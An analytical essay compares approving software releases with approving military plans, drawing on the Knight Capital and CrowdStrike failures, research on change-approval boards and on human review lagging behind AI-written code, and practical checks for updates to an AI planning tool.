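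The delay gives the diplomats two more hours, and the drivers could use the rest. It also makes the inland road too slow. The colonel chose that road as the default so that the mission wouldn't depend on another government. Granting a request about a festival would undo that choice, and nobody would see this from the new departure time.

The colonel should also set a deadline for changes, no later than the last moment the brigade can still call off the march. After that, anyone who wants to remove part of the plan, however senior, should have to show the comparison first. In an emergency there may be no time for a full comparison, but somebody can still ask the officer responsible for that part what else relies on it.

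A one-hour delay would leave the inland road with no margin, and a half-hour delay would leave 30 minutes. Here the colonel has time to send those figures to division and ask how much of the festival the government needs to protect.

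## Approving a military plan and approving a software release compared

Software companies change working systems throughout the day. An engineer at an online shop may alter twelve lines in a program of a million, and customers may be using the result an hour later. Engineers have a routine for approving such changes quickly, without rereading the whole program, and a headquarters with two hours to judge a machine-generated plan may be tempted to copy it.

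### How a software change goes live

Suppose the engineer has changed how the shop calculates delivery charges. She submits a pull request, a proposed change that shows every added and deleted line beside the old version. A colleague reads the differences, asks questions and either approves the change or sends it back. Meanwhile, a server runs automatic tests. Each test gives the program a known case, such as a 3 kg parcel to Leeds, and compares the program's answer with the correct one. A failed test normally blocks the change.

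The shop then releases the new version to perhaps 1% of its customers. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Monitoring software counts errors and abandoned orders. If either count passes a limit the engineers set beforehand, those customers go back to the old version within minutes. Otherwise, the new version goes to 10% of customers and later to everyone.

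A small release provides good evidence because even 1% of customers place many orders. If n orders go through without a failure, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a software release processes 10,000 orders without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.03%. A brigade marches to the port only once, and after one success the same formula gives a bound of 95%, so the colonel learns almost nothing about how good the plan was.

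The two kinds of approval also differ in other ways.

| | Software release | Military plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Engineers can usually restore the old version in minutes | Units can turn back for a while, but lost surprise and lost lives don't return |
| Test environment | A close copy of the real system, with real past orders | Exercises and simulations that leave out much of the real situation |
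| Opponent | Usually none, except for attackers looking for security holes | An enemy who wants the plan to fail and adapts to it |
| Size of the change | Often a few dozen lines in a system that already works | Often a whole new plan, written for one occasion |
| Speed of feedback | Seconds to hours | Hours to months, through reports that may be wrong |
| Who answers for harm | Mainly the company, through fines, lawsuits and lost customers | The commander and the government, including under the law of war |

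The contrast is weaker in computer security, where a release can reveal a weakness to an opponent. When a company fixes a security hole, attackers can compare the new version with the old one, find the hole and attack customers who haven't updated.

### Knight Capital

A software release, like a military plan, can do harm faster than anyone can undo it, so reversibility separates the two less clearly than it seems to. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator, the SEC, traces the loss to a server that a technician missed.

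Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. On 27 July its technicians began installing the code in stages on eight servers, but one technician didn't copy it to the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, engineers had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and they never retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

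When the market opened, seven servers worked properly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven good servers, but this activated Power Peg on those servers too and made things worse.

Installing the software gradually had not exposed the fault, because the orders that triggered it belonged to a stock exchange programme that started only on 1 August. A small first step tests only the parts of a system that it uses. For example, sending an advance party of light trucks across a bridge doesn't show whether the bridge can carry a brigade's tanks.

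Knight also had warnings and limits, but they weren't set up to stop trading. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but the company hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but that limit could not stop the router. The main monitoring screen didn't show the limits, so the person watching it had to remember them. The technology team had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, and kept looking for the cause while the orders continued. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading.

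Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC found that a simple written double-check could have revealed the missed server.

### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start and download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

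CrowdStrike published its root-cause analysis in August 2024. Its software uses rules to examine activity on a computer, and the company often updates these rules in small data files. One type of rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the mismatch did no harm. The rule released on 19 July needed an actual value there, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. An automatic checker had passed the file because it was built on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values.

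CrowdStrike had tested its program in stages, but it sent these data files to all its customers at once. It has since begun releasing them in stages. Delta Air Lines, one of the worst-hit customers, cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days. It told the SEC in August 2024 that the outage had cost it about $380 million in revenue and $170 million in extra expenses.

Knight and CrowdStrike each had a way to undo a software release, but neither worked. Knight's old version contained the fault, and CrowdStrike's customers couldn't receive the fix. A colonel who approves a march assuming the column can turn back should therefore ask how it would turn back and whether the drivers would hear the order.

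### When a step can still be undone

Whether someone can reverse a step in time depends on three durations:

time to notice + time to undo < time until the harm is permanent

Both companies failed this test by a wide margin. The brigade can pass it at the junction, which the leading vehicles reach at 21:00. If division learns at 20:30 that the coast road is closed and takes 15 minutes to tell the colonel, who needs another ten to reach the leading battalion, the order arrives at 20:55, with five minutes to spare. If the news takes half an hour to reach the colonel, the order arrives at 21:10, which is too late.

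Armed forces have sometimes carefully designed steps to be reversible. During the Cold War, American nuclear bombers could take off on a warning and fly to a fixed point, where they turned back unless they received a coded order to continue, so they would come home if the radio failed. The brigade's column follows the same principle by taking the inland road unless the neighbouring state's consent arrives.

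Returning a force to its starting point doesn't always restore the earlier situation, however. In August 1914 Germany could have sent its reservists home, but Russia and France would still have seen them called up. Software engineers rarely face this problem, because customers who see a shop introduce and then withdraw a delivery charge don't treat it as a threat to their security.

### Whether approval catches mistakes

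Many companies send important software changes to an outside board for approval, much as a brigade sends a plan to a higher headquarters. In *Streamlining change approval*, DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, reports that outside approval slowed delivery. DORA found no evidence that a more formal external process led to a lower change fail rate, the share of releases that need immediate repair. The data also supported the idea that slow approval leads companies to save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

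These results come from the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle), which draws on six years of research involving more than 31,000 professionals. They show an association, so they don't establish what effect boards have. A company with fragile systems may set up a board because its releases keep failing, which could hide some of the board's benefit.

*Implementing technology change*, from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), draws on records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Review boards approved over 90% of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none all year. Yet 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. The FCA suggests that many boards work like "flight control", scheduling changes without really checking them.

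The boards may still have been useful. Major changes are harder, and engineers may prepare more carefully when they know a board will question them. The FCA also found that firms with longer-established governance arrangements had fewer incidents. But board members should worry if they never reject a change, for the same reason that a brigade should worry if it approves 20 plans without amending any.

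DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during the work, supported by automatic tests. The board can then concentrate on coordination and on deciding trade-offs that affect the whole business. By the same logic, an officer in the brigade who knows the roads but didn't run the planning tool should check the route, and division should decide whether arriving late is worse than depending on another government. Sending the whole order up for general approval would take time and probably catch few errors.

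### What happened when output doubled

Review becomes harder when software produces the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. None of the researchers worked for the company.

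The 564 developers who were active in at least three months submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month each in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes were happening at the company during this period, and the researchers' more cautious main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. They also call the company a near-best case, because it was keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools.

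The company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that AI software reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged into the product | 91% | 85% |

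About half of all pull requests received a human approval with no comment, both before and after. The share of changes that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell by six percentage points.

The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as the researchers conclude. If a quarter of the new code had broken the product immediately, engineers would surely have reverted it. Someone who wants to cut human review could go further and cite the rate as proof that review did little good.

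A revert happens only after someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change. Suppose 4 changes in 100 are faulty, and engineers notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is 2%. Suppose that later 8 in 100 are faulty, but people read less of the code and notice and revert only a quarter of them. The revert rate is still 2%, but the faults left in the product have risen from 2 to 6 per 100 changes. If the company also makes three times as many changes, the product gains 18 faults in the time it used to gain 2.

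Engineers may also repair a fault with another change instead of reverting the first. The researchers estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, AI raised a developer's bug fixes to 2.6 times the earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. They can't tell from their data whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. A separate check found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. The data don't include outages, and counting reverts misses code that works today but will be hard to maintain next year.

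An army that counted how often commanders recalled a plan would have the same difficulty, because the count would miss plans whose flaws nobody noticed and plans whose flaws were noticed too late for a recall.

Survey results are more worrying than the revert rate. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals, found that those who used AI more reported faster delivery but also more instability, meaning failed releases and unplanned repairs. The analysis found no sign that AI use reduced the damage that instability does to products. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to an increase in changes without strong automated testing and fast feedback. The survey data are self-reported, but they cover failures that the revert rate can miss.

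It is less clear how many AI-written changes go through without human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written in popular public projects. Yet *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the typical project merges almost nothing without review. The counting method probably explains much of the gap. The first figure pools all pull requests, so a few very busy projects can dominate it, while the second weights each project equally. Someone may also read a change without leaving a comment.

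Projects seem to decide by risk when to skip review of agents' work, skipping it for 69% of changes to tests but only 25% of bug fixes. A headquarters could sensibly ration attention the same way, by reviewing every border crossing in a plan but only a sample of the fuel stops. The changes that people do review may also be getting less thought. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of change, though longer changes could explain part of that.

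### What carries over to plans

Reviewing only the differences, as software reviewers do, works well when a headquarters amends a plan it has already checked. It works less well for a new plan, which has no approved earlier version to compare against. The staff can instead keep standard plans, such as one for a rehearsed road march, and have the tool mark every departure from them. The reviewer then reads 15 differences instead of 40 pages. As with any amendment, someone still has to trace what else each difference affects, because the effect of a small change can appear much later, as it did seven years after Knight's engineers moved one counter in 2005.

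Criteria for stopping may be the most useful thing to borrow. Engineers set them before a release because people who have worked on something for weeks tend to explain away the first bad signs. The colonel's fuel limit at the junction works this way, and the staff can add others:

- If more than 40 vehicles have broken down by 20:00, the column halts and the colonel decides again.
- If nobody can reach division for 30 minutes, the column does not enter another country.

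Each criterion needs a numerical limit, a person who watches it, and an action that person can take without asking permission. Knight Capital had a limit and a monitoring screen, but neither was connected to the router that sent its orders. An enemy who learned the criteria could exploit them, for example by jamming the radio for 31 minutes if the limit is 30, so the staff should keep them secret and let the colonel overrule them.

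Small first steps suit the parts of a plan that the enemy can't see or exploit. The brigade can send one company's trucks along the first 20 km and measure their fuel use. It can test the radio link at the junction, or have one battalion load its vehicles before the other battalions start. Each test checks for a different weakness at little risk.

In an attack, a small first step can be worse than none. A simple model by the engineer Frederick Lanchester shows why. If two equally good forces exchange aimed fire until one is destroyed, the larger force ends with

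√(larger² − smaller²)

survivors. A hundred attackers who fight 80 defenders all at once win with 60 left. If they go in four groups of 25, one after another, the defenders destroy every group and still have 62 people. Real battles are much messier, but commanders have good reason to avoid attacking with 1% of their force to see what happens.

A trial run of a military plan also warns the enemy. The exiles' early air raid before the Bay of Pigs landing was, in effect, a small first release, and the Joint Chiefs had opposed it partly for this reason. A shop that tests a new delivery charge on 1% of its customers doesn't face this problem. Military planners can rehearse elsewhere or run a simulation, but they learn less about the real enemy that way.

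Software firms accept some failures because they can usually refund an order or restore a file, and because they learn from the failures. Deaths can't be reversed, so a commander can't treat the first company across a river as a test sample. Soldiers do take risks so that others can learn, on reconnaissance for example, but the commander has to justify that risk on its own merits. Civilians on the far bank also face the risk, and they haven't agreed to it.

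### Reviews without blame

After an outage, many software companies hold a blameless review to find out why the mistake behind it was so easy to make. The people involved describe what they saw, believed and did, and the company promises not to punish honest mistakes. At Knight Capital, dismissing the technician who missed the eighth server would still have left the next technician with nobody to check the work.

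A good review also looks for similar faults elsewhere. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The company corrected that desk's procedures but, according to the SEC, didn't ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Ten months later, one of those systems sent wrong orders.

Armies already have something close to this. In US Army after-action reviews, soldiers of all ranks discuss what they planned, what happened and why. These reviews are easiest to run after exercises. If people have died unlawfully, a promise of no blame could protect someone who should stand trial.

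The US military deals with this conflict in aircraft accidents by running two investigations. A safety board looks for causes and can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. A separate legal investigation gathers its own evidence and can lead to charges. Both are also needed when a machine-generated plan kills civilians. After a strike like the one on the school in Minab, the safety board would examine why the analysts' warning never reached the targeting database, while legal investigators would examine who approved the target and how carefully they did so.

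### When the planning tool itself changes

Approving a bad plan affects one operation, but approving a vendor's bad update to a planning tool affects every plan the tool makes afterwards, in every headquarters that uses it. Even a small mistake in an update could presumably make many recommendations invalid, since a single correction would have removed most of one vendor's invalid recommendations in DASH-2.

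An ordinary software review might not catch a new version that produces bad plans. An engineer can confirm that the program runs, is secure and answers quickly, but a logistics officer is needed to notice that it has started to route tankers across a bridge built for cars. The release check therefore needs people who know planning, and they should judge the plans as well as the code.

The best way for people approving a software release to judge it is to run the old and new versions on the same problems. For example, a headquarters could keep 300 past problems and have planners judge the results without knowing which version produced them.

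| | New version viable | New version not viable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version viable | 258 | 12 | 270 |
| Old version not viable | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 276 | 24 | 300 |

An update can raise a planning tool's score on a set of test problems from 90% to 92% and still break 12 plans that used to work. If all 12 involve river crossings, a brigade that has to cross a river is worse off than before. Planners should read those 12 plans first, and they should add new test problems regularly, because a vendor who knows the old ones can tune the tool to them.

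After this comparison, the headquarters can run the new version in the background for a week or two while officers keep using the old one. Engineers call this shadow mode. The new version receives the same real orders and reports, but nobody acts on its plans. No vehicle moves and the enemy sees nothing, so the planning tool can have a realistic trial, which a military plan usually can't. One headquarters can then adopt the update before the others do.

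The same checks should apply to data as to code. CrowdStrike's faulty file skipped the staged release partly because it updated the rules and left the main program unchanged. In a planning tool, a new road database, a revised table of fuel rates, or a new language model that the supplier installs without changing the interface can change as many plans as new code can.

Staff should also record which versions of the tool, model and data produced each plan. If someone later finds a fault, the headquarters can list every plan made with the faulty version and recheck those still in use. Restoring the old version of the tool takes minutes, but it does not correct a plan that a commander has already signed.

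### How the US military authorises the software

Before a program can run on a US military network, a senior official normally has to sign an authority to operate. By signing, the official accepts the system's cybersecurity risk on behalf of the organisation. Teams have traditionally prepared long files of evidence for this, and the process could take months or more than a year. A team with strong automatic monitoring can instead earn a continuing authorisation, which lets it release updates without a new approval for each one, much as a software company does.

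Since early 2025 the Pentagon has been trying to buy and approve software faster. On 6 March 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that gave preference to the department's special purchasing route for software, which involves frequent releases. In May the department announced Software Fast Track, under which suppliers provide a list of their software's components and an outside security assessment, and AI tools help officials judge the risk. In September it published a new framework for managing cyber risk, which has five phases from design to operations and replaces periodic checklists with automation and constant monitoring.

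Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the newest AI models to be available to his department within 30 days of their public release. It sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and lists authorisations and testing among the obstacles to remove. Agent Network is one of the strategy's leading projects.

There is a good case for approving software releases faster. An old program with known security holes is dangerous, and a headquarters that waits 18 months for a correction has to work with the fault until then. DORA's findings on slow outside approval also support this.

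However, an authority to operate is mainly a judgment about whether a system is safe to have on the network. A planning tool could pass with no security faults and still produce a plan that sends heat-seeking weapons into cloud. The testing standards in the directive on autonomous weapons don't seem to cover such a tool. The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing could examine such tools, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The Government Accountability Office's survey showed that a headquarters also can't count on anyone monitoring the tool after release.

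A headquarters could close much of this gap by requiring a second signature. The authorising official would still accept the cyber risk, and the chief of plans would confirm that planners had compared the new version with the old one and read the plans that the new version made worse. At 20 minutes for each of 300 plans, reading the new version's output takes 100 hours. Split among ten planners, that is ten hours each, or more than a working day every month if new models arrive monthly. Ordinary software can shorten this by first checking unit names, bridge limits and fuel totals. If the headquarters can't spare the remaining hours, it can skip a release and keep the version its planners have already tested.
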